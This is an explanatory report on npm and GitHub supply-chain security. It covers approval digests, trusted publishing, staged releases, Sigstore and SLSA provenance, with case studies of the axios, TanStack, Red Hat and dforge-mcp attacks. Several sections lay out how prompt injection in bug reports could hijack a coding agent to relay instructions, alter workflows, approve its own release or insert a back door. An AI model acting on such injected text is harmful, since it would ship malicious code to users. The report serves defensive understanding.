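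In the example, A contains the workflow, the script and the list, while S contains only the workflow, so the approval is unsound. To enforce a sound approval, a checking program computes a digest of each file in S and combines the digests into one. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The program stores the combined digest with the approval and recalculates it just before the run. If the two values differ, it asks for a new approval.

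Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories, each with a file that somebody might be asked to approve. 542 commits changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those 542 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. A check on the approved file alone would have missed all 296, though they were ordinary changes, not attacks. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen chose the repositories because their workflows rely on other files, so the result doesn't apply to projects in general.

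A sound standing approval would have needed renewal after 542 commits, about one in ten, compared with 246 if it covered only the first file. For a single release, it is simpler to approve a specific commit and run exactly that commit. This covers every file in the repository, but any later edit ends the approval, so it doesn't suit a lasting permission, such as letting an agent always run a certain deployment command.

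Choosing the files for the set is harder than computing the digest. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do both for four tasks. They computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 usable runs, and their sets covered all the necessary files in 59. But in 16 attempts at the same cloud deployment, they produced five different sets, and in two attempts the set contained none of the 42 files that described what to deploy. Those two approvals had valid digests and would have let anyone change the deployment. Hossen therefore recommends that the checking program compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads.

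A check on the authority set would not have stopped the attack on Cline. In the chain that Khan described, the altered files were in the cache, outside the repository, so the nightly workflow and everything it read from the repository would have matched the approved versions. The workflow looked up its saved packages by a fingerprint of the project's dependency list, and that fingerprint didn't show whether the packages themselves had changed. The check would have passed, and the intruder could still have taken the tokens. It would also have missed the February release, because publishing with a stolen token doesn't involve a workflow run that anyone could approve.

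Hossen says his guarantee covers only files in the repository and leaves package registries, secrets and other outside state to separate controls. Within that limit, it would make an approval rule like Nx's harder to bypass, for example by changing a build script after the approval. A release job that also loads files from a cache needs to verify them or, more simply, avoid using the cache.

### Separating untrusted text from releases

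The Cline case suggests a rule for defenders: a job that reads untrusted text should share no writable state with a job that can release software. To apply it, a maintainer can list everything the first job is able to write (W) and everything the second reads (R). The two lists should have nothing in common:

W ∩ R = ∅

At Cline, the agent's job and the release job shared a cache, which appears in neither job's token permissions. On a laptop, the agent and the release process can share the whole home folder, including its logins and agent settings. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers is therefore safer on a separate machine than on the one the maintainer uses for releases.

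The lists also have to account for jobs that pass untrusted text on to other jobs. Suppose the agent that sorts bug reports posts a summary, and the coding agent reads it before fixing the bug. An attacker who has hijacked the first agent can use the summary to pass instructions to the second, which has more access. The coding agent is then reading untrusted text, even if it never opens the original report.

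The date fix itself will always involve some overlap, because the agent reads a stranger's report and writes code that the maintainer intends to release. Somebody should therefore review the code before it reaches the release job. The review must cover changes to build scripts, workflow files and agent settings, since any of these can alter what a later job does. The release job should then build the reviewed commit on a fresh machine without a shared cache, which will usually make the build slower.

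## Do short-lived publishing credentials prevent a malicious release?

A release job on a fresh machine still has to prove to npm that it may publish the date package. The maintainer could store an npm token with the code host for the job to read, but then anyone who copies the token can publish from another computer, as someone did with Cline's. Since July 2025, npm has also accepted a credential that a workflow obtains for a single release and that expires within minutes. With this method, there is no publishing token to steal between releases. An attacker can still take over the release job or find another way to publish, and both happened in the spring of 2026.

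### npm's token reforms

npm's classic tokens gave broad access and could last indefinitely. In September 2025, attackers used Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), to compromise 195 npm packages and upload more than 500 malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. GitHub, which owns npm, responded with a plan built on three ways to publish. Maintainers could publish by hand with a second authentication factor, such as a code from a phone. They could use a granular token, which has narrower permissions and would expire after seven days. Or they could use trusted publishing.

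The next month, GitHub limited new granular tokens to 90 days, a looser limit than seven days (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025). These tokens previously had no maximum lifetime. GitHub then stopped issuing classic tokens and scheduled the existing ones to stop working on 19 November (*npm security update*, 2025). According to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026), GitHub completed the overhaul in December. A maintainer who logs in to publish from a laptop now gets a session of about two hours.

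Build machines can't enter a code from somebody's phone, so npm lets a granular token skip the second factor. For up to 90 days, such a token works much like a classic one. GitHub said in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that these tokens would lose the ability to change accounts and package settings in early August 2026, and the ability to publish directly around January 2027. After that, they would only be able to read private packages and submit releases for a person to approve.

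A second factor doesn't always prevent credential theft. The Hacker News describes how the maintainer of the chalk package gave up both a login and a one-time code in response to a phishing email. Shorter token lifetimes also do little against automated theft. A seven-day limit would barely have slowed the new version of Shai-Hulud that spread in August 2026 from keyv, a caching library, to more than 1,280 packages within hours. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the worm took publishing tokens from build machines and used them to republish the token owners' packages.

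### How trusted publishing works

With trusted publishing, the workflow proves its identity instead of presenting a stored token. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes the exchange at PyPI, and npm's version works in much the same way:

1. The maintainer tells npm in advance which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. At release time, the workflow asks GitHub for an OIDC identity token (OIDC stands for OpenID Connect). This is a short-lived statement, signed by GitHub, of which workflow run is making the request. GitHub issues one only if the maintainer has given the workflow permission to ask.
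3. The workflow sends the identity token to npm.
4. npm checks the signature and compares the token's claims with the maintainer's settings. A claim is a single fact in the token, such as the name of the repository.
5. If the claims match, npm returns a short-lived publishing credential.
6. The workflow uploads the package with that credential.

Optimism, a blockchain project that switched to this method in 2026, says the credential lasts for minutes and covers a single package. A workflow that several packages trust can get a credential for each.

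The protection depends on which claims the registry compares. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, warns registries not to rely only on the generic claims that every identity token contains, because for many providers these don't identify the publisher well enough. npm and PyPI check more than that:

| Registry and build service | What the maintainer specifies | Can the maintainer restrict the branch or tag? |
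|---|---|---|
| npm with GitHub | Owner, repository and workflow filename; optionally an environment | No |
| npm with GitLab | Namespace, project and path of the CI file; optionally an environment | No |
| npm with CircleCI | Organisation, project, pipeline definition and source repository; optionally contexts | No |
| PyPI with GitHub | Repository, workflow and environment | Not in GitHub's instructions |
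| PyPI with CircleCI | Source repository, among other things | Yes, optionally |

The last column concerns the ref, the name of the branch or tag from which a build ran. GitHub includes the ref in the identity token, so a registry could check it. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how intruders published Red Hat packages from throwaway branches in June 2026 because npm didn't check the ref. npm still lists no ref setting for any of the three services. CircleCI documents one for PyPI but doesn't say when PyPI added it, and GitHub's PyPI instructions don't mention one. Neither registry seems to check the ref for projects on GitHub yet.

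npm also checks the workflow's filename but not its contents. Suppose the maintainer lets the coding agent push to every branch except main, and its token also covers workflow files. A workflow with the expected name on any of those branches would satisfy npm, so the agent could publish without touching main.

Since September 2026, a package can have up to ten of these configurations. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a release needs to match only one of them, so adding a strict configuration doesn't block releases that match a looser one. Before the change, GitHub says, some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that their one configuration couldn't cover. That may be why Cline had a stored token for its nightly versions.

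### Axios: publishing around the workflow

axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests. Willison (2026), in *31st March 2026*, put its downloads at 101 million a week. On that day, an attacker published two malicious versions that gave remote control of any computer on which they ran successfully. They were available for about three hours before npm removed them, according to Datadog Security Labs.

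According to the maintainers' account, quoted in Openwall (2026), an attacker spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer, including with a fake Slack workspace and a Teams meeting. The attacker then used malware to take over the maintainer's computer, obtained the npm account's credentials and published with them. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by another maintainer, names several prominent JavaScript developers whom the same campaign targeted.

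Datadog reports that the last legitimate version, 1.14.0, came through trusted publishing, whereas the attacker published directly from the account. npm allows this because the older methods, tokens and manual publishing, keep working alongside trusted publishing until the maintainer restricts them.

It is less clear which credential the attacker used. Willison and VentureBeat say it was a long-lived token, and Halborn, a security company, says axios's workflow passed a stored token alongside its OIDC credentials. The maintainers' phrase "npm account credentials" could mean a token or a logged-in session. Willison also noted that axios had an open request to adopt trusted publishing, which seems to contradict Datadog. Perhaps nobody had closed the request after axios adopted it, or the request concerned the older release line. Datadog's claim is about a specific version, so it probably deserves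 more weight than Willison's note from the day of the attack.

Forbidding tokens would have stopped a thief who had only a token, but an intruder who controlled the maintainer's computer might have waited for a login and published by hand. GitHub says it now makes high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. That gives the owner time to react to a takeover, but an intruder working from the owner's computer might not need to take either step.

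### TanStack: a genuine workflow running malicious code

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. Appwrite's *The TanStack npm attack*, citing TanStack's account, places all of them between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The attackers didn't need a stolen npm token. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, they used TanStack's legitimate trusted publishing configuration, and nobody had changed the release workflow.

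SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure builds, traces the attack through three failures:

- **Outsiders' code ran as the project's own.** A workflow that checked proposed changes ran code from a stranger's pull request with the trust GitHub gives to the main repository.
- **That workflow shared a cache with the release.** The stranger's code altered saved packages there, and the release workflow later loaded them, much as Khan had predicted for Cline.
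- **Code inside the release job could reach the job's identity.** The altered packages obtained the identity token and published directly, so the workflow's own conditions for publishing never applied.

Short-lived publishing credentials can still be stolen and used for a malicious release, as happened with TanStack. A thief has only minutes to use them, but that was enough time in the TanStack attack, which published 14 releases a minute. GitHub (2025) therefore overstated the protection when it said, at the launch of npm's trusted publishing, that the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". npm's documentation still makes a similar claim.

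GitHub made changes in June that address the first two failures. Its standard step for fetching code no longer fetches outsiders' code in the most commonly exploited kinds of workflow unless the maintainer allows it. The read-only cache rule restricts what such workflows can save. The third failure is harder to fix because the release job needs the identity token to publish. npm now rejects identity tokens from two risky kinds of workflow run, including runs started by a comment on an issue. This helps if strangers can call an agent by commenting, but it wouldn't have stopped the TanStack releases, because their identity token came from the release workflow.

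### A repository name that changes hands

The third case is a flaw that Bloom Security discovered and that no known attack has used. When a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, npm records the repository by owner and name. If the maintainer later renames, transfers or deletes the repository, someone else may be able to register the old name. Bloom Security showed with its own package that the new owner of the name could then publish.

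GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) says that npm didn't check this number. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the check was missing only until the first successful release from that repository. Packages that had already published this way were therefore not exposed, but those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing and never used it could be.

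A GitHub spokesperson told Help Net Security that GitHub had validated the report and shipped fixes. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub hasn't confirmed Bloom's count of more than 1,500 packages, and outsiders can't check it because Bloom hasn't published the names. By Bloom's count, the packages had just over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

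In April, GitHub (2026) had already announced permanent numbers in the claims that cloud providers check, to guard against the same danger. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced the fix on 2 October, 118 days later. Bloom says the same weakness affected projects on GitLab. GitHub's statement refers to any "repository or project name", which suggests that the new expiry covers GitLab projects too.

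Bloom argues that coding agents make such flaws more serious because they install packages without much review. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install up to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. The estimate comes from Bloom's own customers, so it may not be typical. Agents could also cause the problem when maintainers ask them to tidy up old repositories. Maintainers should first remove any trusted publishing configuration that names those repositories.

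### Push access as publish access

PyPI advises maintainers not to let anyone start a trusted publishing workflow if they wouldn't give that person an API token. The same applies to a coding agent that can push to the release branch.

An intruder who can push to a repository may need little else to publish a malicious release. On 9 September 2026, someone with stolen push access to a small package, dforge-mcp, changed three lines so that any push to the main branch started the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, the intruder rewrote the workflow to publish unattended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the malicious version was the latest one for about 36 minutes. The attack on keyv began similarly. Somebody took over a GitHub account, pushed to the main branch and made a release. Neither release needed a stolen npm token,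 and both had valid provenance, a signed record of where the build took place.

People carried out both attacks, but npm would treat a hijacked agent with the same access the same way. The agent's token for the date package should therefore not be able to edit workflow files or push to main.

### What each remedy would have changed

Four remedies come up repeatedly in the advice to maintainers, and each stops a different kind of release.

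| Remedy | axios | TanStack | Naming flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid npm tokens | Stops a stolen token, but not an intruder who can pass the second factor | No effect | No effect |
| Protected release environment | No effect | May add an approval, but the reviewer would see an unchanged workflow | Little effect, since the attacker sets the rules in the new repository |
| Identity token only for the publishing job | No effect | Stops build code from publishing directly, but not from altering the package | No effect |
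| Staged publishing only | Holds a release made with a token that can only stage | Holds all 84 versions for approval | Holds the release for approval |

Maintainers can forbid publishing with tokens by selecting an npm setting that also requires a second factor for publishing by hand. npm recommends checking that trusted publishing works before selecting it, and revoking leftover tokens afterwards. The setting would have prevented the February release of Cline. Trusted publishing doesn't yet support projects that build on their own machines, so they have to publish by hand or keep a token.

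A protected release environment is a set of rules on GitHub that a job must satisfy before it can run. The maintainer can require the job to come from the main branch and have another person's approval. If the maintainer also enters the environment's name in the npm configuration, npm rejects any identity token that doesn't include that name. This supplies the missing ref restriction, as Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains. A workflow on a throwaway branch can't run in the environment, so its identity token lacks the claim that npm requires.

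A required reviewer would probably have paused the dforge-mcp release too. But the requirement doesn't stop anyone who can remove the reviewer or approve the job themselves, and that may include an agent working under the maintainer's own account. A maintainer who works alone has nobody else to review the release, and a second account on the same laptop adds little protection. Any older npm configuration that doesn't name the environment also has to be removed, because a job that matches it could publish without review.

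xcookie's *Trusted Publishing with GitHub Actions* recommends restricting the identity token to the publishing job, which takes a little more work. npm's own example instead gives the whole workflow permission to request the token, and it installs packages, builds, tests and publishes in a single job. A malicious dependency that runs during the tests can then get the token. It is safer to split the workflow into two jobs, so that the first builds and tests the package without the permission, and the second has the permission and uploads the finished package without running any of the project's code.

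At TanStack, this would have kept the altered packages in the cache away from the identity token, as long as the publishing job didn't also load the cache. The altered packages could still have inserted malicious code into whatever the first job built, and the second job would have published it. But the attackers would have had to wait for a normal release and could have compromised only the packages in that release. npm's example does at least turn off the cache, which would have kept the altered packages out of the build.

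### What a hurried approval is worth

With staged publishing, the workflow uploads a package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, on the npm website or from the command line. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing and refusing direct releases from the workflow. The workflow can't use its OIDC credentials to approve its own release. Since September, the maintainer also can't approve a package until npm has finished scanning it for malware.

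Suppose the agent has fixed the date bug, written the release notes and staged version 2.4.1. The maintainer sees the expected version number and approves the release in ten seconds. This approval is weak evidence that the code is safe. In dforge-mcp, the malicious loader was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file, which a maintainer in a hurry would be unlikely to spot. The release notes don't help much either, because the agent that wrote them may have been hijacked.

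Still, a hurried maintainer would notice an unplanned release, because that only requires knowing that no release was due. Eighty-four TanStack versions appearing in the queue within six minutes should have looked wrong to anyone, as should a release from a repository that the project abandoned a year ago.

A simple model shows how much depends on that. Let u be the share of malicious releases that arrive when the maintainer expects none, and assume that the maintainer rejects all of those. Let c be the chance of spotting malicious code in a release that the maintainer does expect. The share that gets through is then:

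(1 − u)(1 − c)

If u is 80% and c is 10%, the share that gets through is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If the agent instead prepares several releases a day, so that the maintainer is nearly always expecting one and u falls to 10%, the share rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Doubling c to 20% would lower it only to 72%. These percentages are invented, and GitHub's announcements don't report how many staged releases maintainers reject. Still, the example suggests that a project should group an agent's fixes into a few planned releases instead of asking for approval after every fix.

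The approval also has to come from a person. If the agent runs on a laptop that is logged in to the maintainer's npm account and also generates the one-time codes, a hijacked agent may be able to approve its own release. GitHub suggests approving from a trusted device. A phone or security key that the agent can't operate is a better second factor, though the maintainer can still be tricked into using it.

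### Adoption

PyPI (2025) reported that about 45,000 projects had set up trusted publishing. For npm, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) says that the method covers "a large majority of npm publishers by CI provider", which counts publishers who could use the method, whether or not they do. Projects can also set up trusted publishing without using it, as with the packages that Bloom found exposed, whose configuration had never published anything. Neither figure shows how many projects have also turned off their tokens.

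InfoQ (2026) describes both trusted and staged publishing on npm as opt-in and unevenly adopted. New defaults should make staging more common, because a configuration created since 3 September 2026 can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing. Configurations created before 20 May still publish directly, so many early adopters of trusted publishing have no approval step. npm tells maintainers who want to change an existing configuration to replace it, and they then have two days to make the first release with the new one.

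## What does a signature on an artifact prove?

The malicious TanStack, keyv and dforge-mcp releases all carried valid signatures, because a signature is evidence of where a file came from, and a harmful file can come from the legitimate source. Suppose someone about to install version 2.4.1 of the date package wants to know whether it is the file the maintainer released. A digest identifies the file, a signature binds the digest to a key, and a certificate binds the key to an identity.

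### Digests, signatures and certificates

The digests in npm's signed records come from SHA-512, an algorithm that turns a file of any size into a 512-bit fingerprint, usually written as 128 characters. An attacker adding harmful code without changing the digest would have to try about 2⁵¹² versions of the file, far more than any computer could.

A digest doesn't show who made the file. If the maintainer posts the digest on the same web page as the download, an intruder who controls the page can replace both.

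To sign the file, the maintainer needs a pair of linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key for everyone else. The maintainer's software combines the private key with the digest to produce the signature. The user's software then computes the digest of the downloaded file and uses the public key to check the signature against it:

signature = Sign(private key, digest)

Verify(public key, digest, signature) → valid or invalid

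Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes verification. But an attacker can create a different pair of keys and claim that the public one belongs to the maintainer. To guard against this, an organisation called a certificate authority checks who holds the key, then signs a certificate that links the public key to that identity. The user's computer already trusts the authority's own key, so it can check the certificate.

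Software companies have worked this way for decades. Microsoft announced Authenticode, its system for signing Windows programs, in 1996 (Kalu and Davis, 2025, *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*). The owner usually has to protect the private key for as long as the certificate lasts, often a year or more. If someone steals the key, the owner also has to get every user's computer to stop accepting it.

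### OpenAI's signing certificates

OpenAI had to do this twice in the spring of 2026. On 31 March, a GitHub workflow that signs its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the malicious axios versions. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser. It also had the material for notarization, Apple's malware check for signed applications. By default, macOS blocks downloaded applications that Apple hasn't notarized.

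OpenAI judged that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the job received the certificate. It found no altered software and no unexpected notarizations. But a thief with the key could have made a fake ChatGPT application look genuine, so OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised and signed new versions of its applications with a different certificate.

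OpenAI scheduled full revocation of the old certificate for 8 May, 38 days after the exposure. Revoking it sooner could have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine applications that they hadn't yet updated. The wait was less risky because OpenAI had blocked new notarizations under the old certificate by 10 April. From then on, macOS would have refused to open a newly signed fake unless the user deliberately overrode the block.

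OpenAI attributes the exposure to a misconfigured workflow, which referred to an outside component by a tag that the component's owner could move, instead of by a fixed commit. The workflow also had no release-age rule to hold back newly published package versions. The malicious axios versions were available for only about three hours, so even a one-day rule would have kept them out.

The second exposure came from the TanStack attack on 11 May, three days after the date set for the revocation. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories held signing certificates for the macOS, iOS and Windows applications, and OpenAI also lists its Android signing key as affected. OpenAI found no misuse but replaced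 the certificates again and set 12 June as the date for revoking the macOS one.

A certificate is public, so storing it in a repository is dangerous when its private key is stored there too. Any person or agent with access to the repository can then copy the key. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the thief got a signing key. A company in that position has to replace the key anyway, because a signature made by a thief looks the same as one made by the owner.

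### Signing without a lasting key

Sigstore, an open-source project that several technology companies support, avoids long-lived signing keys. Sigstore's *Overview* describes a method in which the signer creates a key for a single signature. For the date package, the release job would go through these steps:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. It sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with the job's OIDC identity token from GitHub.
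3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
4. The program signs with the private key and then discards it.
5. It sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of signatures. Rekor adds a timestamp.

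By the time anyone installs the package, the certificate has almost certainly expired. The user's software therefore has to check that the signing took place while the certificate was valid:

time of issue ≤ time in the log ≤ time of issue + 10 minutes

The verifier also checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate chains back to Sigstore's trusted keys, and that the certificate names the identity the user expects. The identity check matters because an attacker can get a valid certificate for a workflow in another repository.

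Rekor's entries are hard to alter unnoticed because it arranges them in a Merkle tree, in which each digest covers the two below it. The top digest covers the whole log, and Rekor signs it. Changing an old entry would also change the top digest, so anyone who had kept an earlier one could detect the change. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies one neighbouring digest from each level of the tree. For n entries, that is about log₂ n digests, or roughly 30 for a billion entries.

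The log can expose a fraudulent signature but can't prevent one. If a thief signs something as the date package's release workflow, the maintainer can find an entry that doesn't match any planned release, but only if someone checks the log. According to Sigstore's account of its security model, Fulcio doesn't monitor for certificates issued to the wrong people, so the owners of the identities have to do it.

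If OpenAI's workflow had used this method, the malicious axios version would have found no lasting key to steal. But Sigstore isn't an option for Mac applications, because macOS relies on certificates from Apple. The method also moves part of the risk to the identity token. Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity, so malicious code that obtains the token inside a release job can get a certificate in the workflow's name, as happened in the TanStack attack.

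### What the signed record contains

A release job on npm signs more than the package's digest. It signs the whole provenance record, which contains the digest, so the signature covers the file as well. DeHamer (2023), in *feat: SLSA 1.0 provenance statement*, published a complete test record when he updated npm's format. A shortened one for the date package might look like this:

| Field | Value in this release | What it tells the user |
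|---|---|---|
| Subject: name | date-package 2.4.1 | Which package the record describes |
| Subject: digest | 9f2c41… (SHA-512) | Which exact file it describes |
| External parameter: repository | maintainer/date-package | Where the workflow came from |
| External parameter: path | release.yml | Which workflow ran |
| External parameter: ref | main | Which branch or tag it ran from |
| Internal parameter: event | push | What started the workflow |
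| Internal parameter: repository ID | 58210347 | The repository's permanent number, which stays the same if the name changes |
| Resolved dependency: commit | 4be17a… | Which snapshot of the code the job fetched |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted machine | Which platform ran the build |
| Invocation | Run 7719, attempt 1 | Where to find the logs |

The format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). People who use the build platform control the external parameters, so SLSA requires the package's verifier to compare them with expected values. A record can have a valid signature and still name the wrong repository. The platform sets the internal parameters, which SLSA treats as trustworthy if the verifier trusts the platform.

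The list of dependencies should contain everything the build fetched, but it is often incomplete. SLSA requires only a best effort, even at its highest level. DeHamer's test record lists one item, the source commit. The record also doesn't directly show traffic between a build and its cache. SLSA makes the platform responsible for keeping the cache safe, so the user has to judge the cache's safety from the name of the builder.

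### The build levels

SLSA's *Build*, part of version 1.2 of the standard, defines four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
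| L3 | A platform that also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Changes to the package during the build |

At L1, anyone can easily forge the record. At L2, forging it takes a deliberate attack, though according to SLSA that attack may be easy. At L3, it requires exploiting a flaw in the platform, which is beyond most attackers.

In practice, L2 and L3 differ in whom the user has to trust. An L2 build runs the project's own scripts and dependencies in the same environment that can request a signature, so the user has to trust everyone who can influence that environment. An L3 platform does not give those people access to the signing. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) places npm's built-in provenance at L2.

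On GitHub, projects can currently reach L3 by building with a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This reduces the number of people who could tamper with the build, but whoever controls the shared workflow can affect every project that uses it.

The provenance record has no field for the SLSA level. Under SLSA, the verifier should work it out from the builder's identity, and the builder should publish which level it claims to meet. A user who reads that a package has "SLSA provenance" therefore learns very little until they look up the builder.

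### What a valid record leaves open

If the date package's signature and record pass every check, the user can be confident that the file hasn't changed since the workflow signed it. The user also knows which workflow signed it and which repository, branch and commit the record lists for the build. How far the user can trust those build details depends on the level.

The signed code can still be harmful. Suppose a prompt injection in a bug report hijacks the coding agent, and the agent adds a back door along with the fix for 29 February. The maintainer merges the change without reading it closely. The release workflow then builds the commit as it should, and every field in the record is correct.

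The named signer may also be dishonest, or may not be a person. With Sigstore, the identity in the date package's certificate is a workflow, and anyone who can start that workflow or change what it builds can make it sign. A long-lived key in a person's name has the same weakness, because the signature proves only that somebody used the key.

The record also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the change. The commit identifier lets a user find and read the code, which is useful in an investigation, but very few people will do this before installing a small date package.

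### Did provenance fail in 2026?

On 1 June 2026, an attacker published 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* reports that every one had valid npm provenance. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account that a malicious editor extension had compromised. Red Hat says none of its released products included the packages. Counting TanStack's 84 versions, 180 malicious releases would have passed a simple test for valid provenance.

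This can reasonably be called a failure, because a control meant to help people recognise genuine software gave attackers a way to make theirs look genuine. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) described the worm that hit TanStack as the first documented npm malware with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. If that were right, the failure would be worse, because the level designed to prevent tampering during a build would not have done so.

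The SLSA project disputes this description. It agrees the signatures were valid but says the build platform didn't meet L3. At L3, one build must not be able to plant false entries in another's cache, reach the platform's secrets or affect a later build's environment. The TanStack attack did all three. The project is defending its own standard, but the published requirements support its claim.

SLSA argues more broadly that the build was compromised but provenance worked as intended, because it accurately recorded where the packages came from. The Red Hat releases fit this view well. The attacker published them from throwaway branches, and npm's record format includes the branch, so the records should have shown those branches. Anyone who accepted releases only from the main branch could have rejected all 96 versions.

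The argument is less convincing for TanStack. Those records correctly listed the repository, the release workflow and the main branch, and a user comparing them with earlier releases would have found nothing wrong. But they were misleading, because most people would take them to mean that the package's contents came from the project's code, and some came from a poisoned cache that the records didn't list. The standard allows for this at L2, but few users who see a valid signature are likely to know that.

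Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because a test step caught a problem after the packages had gone out. The signed fields didn't include that result, but a provenance record identifies its run, so someone could have looked it up. SLSA says that standard verification tools don't do this, and that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

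Moving to L3 would have blocked the cache poisoning at TanStack, but it wouldn't have helped with Red Hat or dforge-mcp, where the intruder changed the repository itself and an isolated platform would still have built the malicious code. Independent rebuilding has a similar limit. If another party builds the same commit on its own machines and gets a different file, the original build may have been compromised, but any malicious code in the commit will be in both files.

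After the axios incident, OpenAI began rolling out release-age rules and software that checks the provenance of new packages. The two devices infected in its second exposure didn't have the new configuration yet, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The age rule probably would have blocked the malicious TanStack versions because they were new, but a provenance check alone probably wouldn't have, because their provenance was valid.

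### Why sign at all?

At TanStack, the same identity token let the attackers both publish and sign. If a thief can get a valid signature by taking over the publishing workflow, signing might seem to add little to the registry's own login rules. Kalu and Davis consider a more general form of this objection, that projects could skip signing if registries were secure enough.

They accept that signing can be redundant when a user downloads a package directly from a well-protected registry, because the registry has already checked the publisher. But those checks apply only at the registry. Suppose a company copies the date package from npm to an internal server, and its developers install it from there. npm's login rules don't stop an administrator of that server, or someone who has broken into it, from replacing the file. The maintainer's signature is copied along with the file, so the developers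 can still detect the change.

Kalu and Davis express this by counting the parties that have to handle the file honestly. There are two when a producer gives software directly to a user, three with a registry in between, and four if the file also passes through a mirror or a company's cache. They regard signing as optional in the first case and important in the last. Signing matters most for isolated networks, where someone may bring in software on a removable drive and nobody can check it against the registry.

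Registries can fail too. Kalu and Davis cite a 2013 break-in at RubyGems, the Ruby language's registry, and a 2016 bug there that could have let someone replace certain packages. A digest from the registry is little help in such a case, because an intruder who can replace the package may be able to replace the digest too.

Provenance also limits what someone can do with a stolen registry login. The axios attacker published outside the project's workflow, so the attacker's versions could not have carried a genuine provenance record from it. Anyone who required that record would have rejected them. An attacker who can only log in to npm can therefore do less than one who controls the build, which is probably the best practical argument for provenance on npm today.

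Kalu and Davis add that coding agents make signatures more useful. An agent may suggest or install a package whose name resembles that of a popular one, but it could automatically check the signature first. That helps only if the agent knows which signer to expect. An attacker can sign the lookalike package with their own identity, and an agent that checks only that the signature is valid will accept it.

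Signing also helps only when publishers sign their packages and the people installing them verify the signatures. In an invented example, if 60% of the packages a company installs are signed and its tools verify signatures on 10% of installations, only about 6% of installations benefit, assuming the two are unrelated. Kalu and Davis cite an interview study of companies and a measurement of four public registries as evidence that adoption is inconsistent, especially in open source. They attribute this partly to weak incentives and uneven tools, but their paper gives no adoption rates.

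Sigstore makes signing much easier for producers because they don't have to look after a key. Verification is still a lot of work for users with many dependencies. According to SLSA, few organisations can check every record for all the software they rely on.

### Whose signature is on an agent's commit?

A package's provenance names a commit but doesn't show who wrote it. Git stores an author's name and email address with each commit, but these are only text that anyone can set. The blog safnet (2025) demonstrated this by copying the details from a genuine commit by GitHub's Copilot into a human's commit, which GitHub then displayed under Copilot's name. The fake lacked the green "Verified" label that GitHub gives to commits with a valid signature, but this didn't reveal the forgery because Copilot didn't sign its genuine commits at the time.

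The lack of signatures also caused trouble for projects that accepted only signed commits, and safnet's author had to switch off that rule before he could accept Copilot's work. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April 2026 that the agent now signs every commit, which makes a fake easier to spot. But a rule requiring signatures no longer keeps the agent out, so a project that relied on the rule to ensure that a person had made each change needs to require review instead.

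Copilot's commits also identify the agent and the user separately. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot is listed as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Each commit message links to the agent's session log, where a reviewer can see why it made a change. The co-author credit shows who started the task, but not whether that person read the result.

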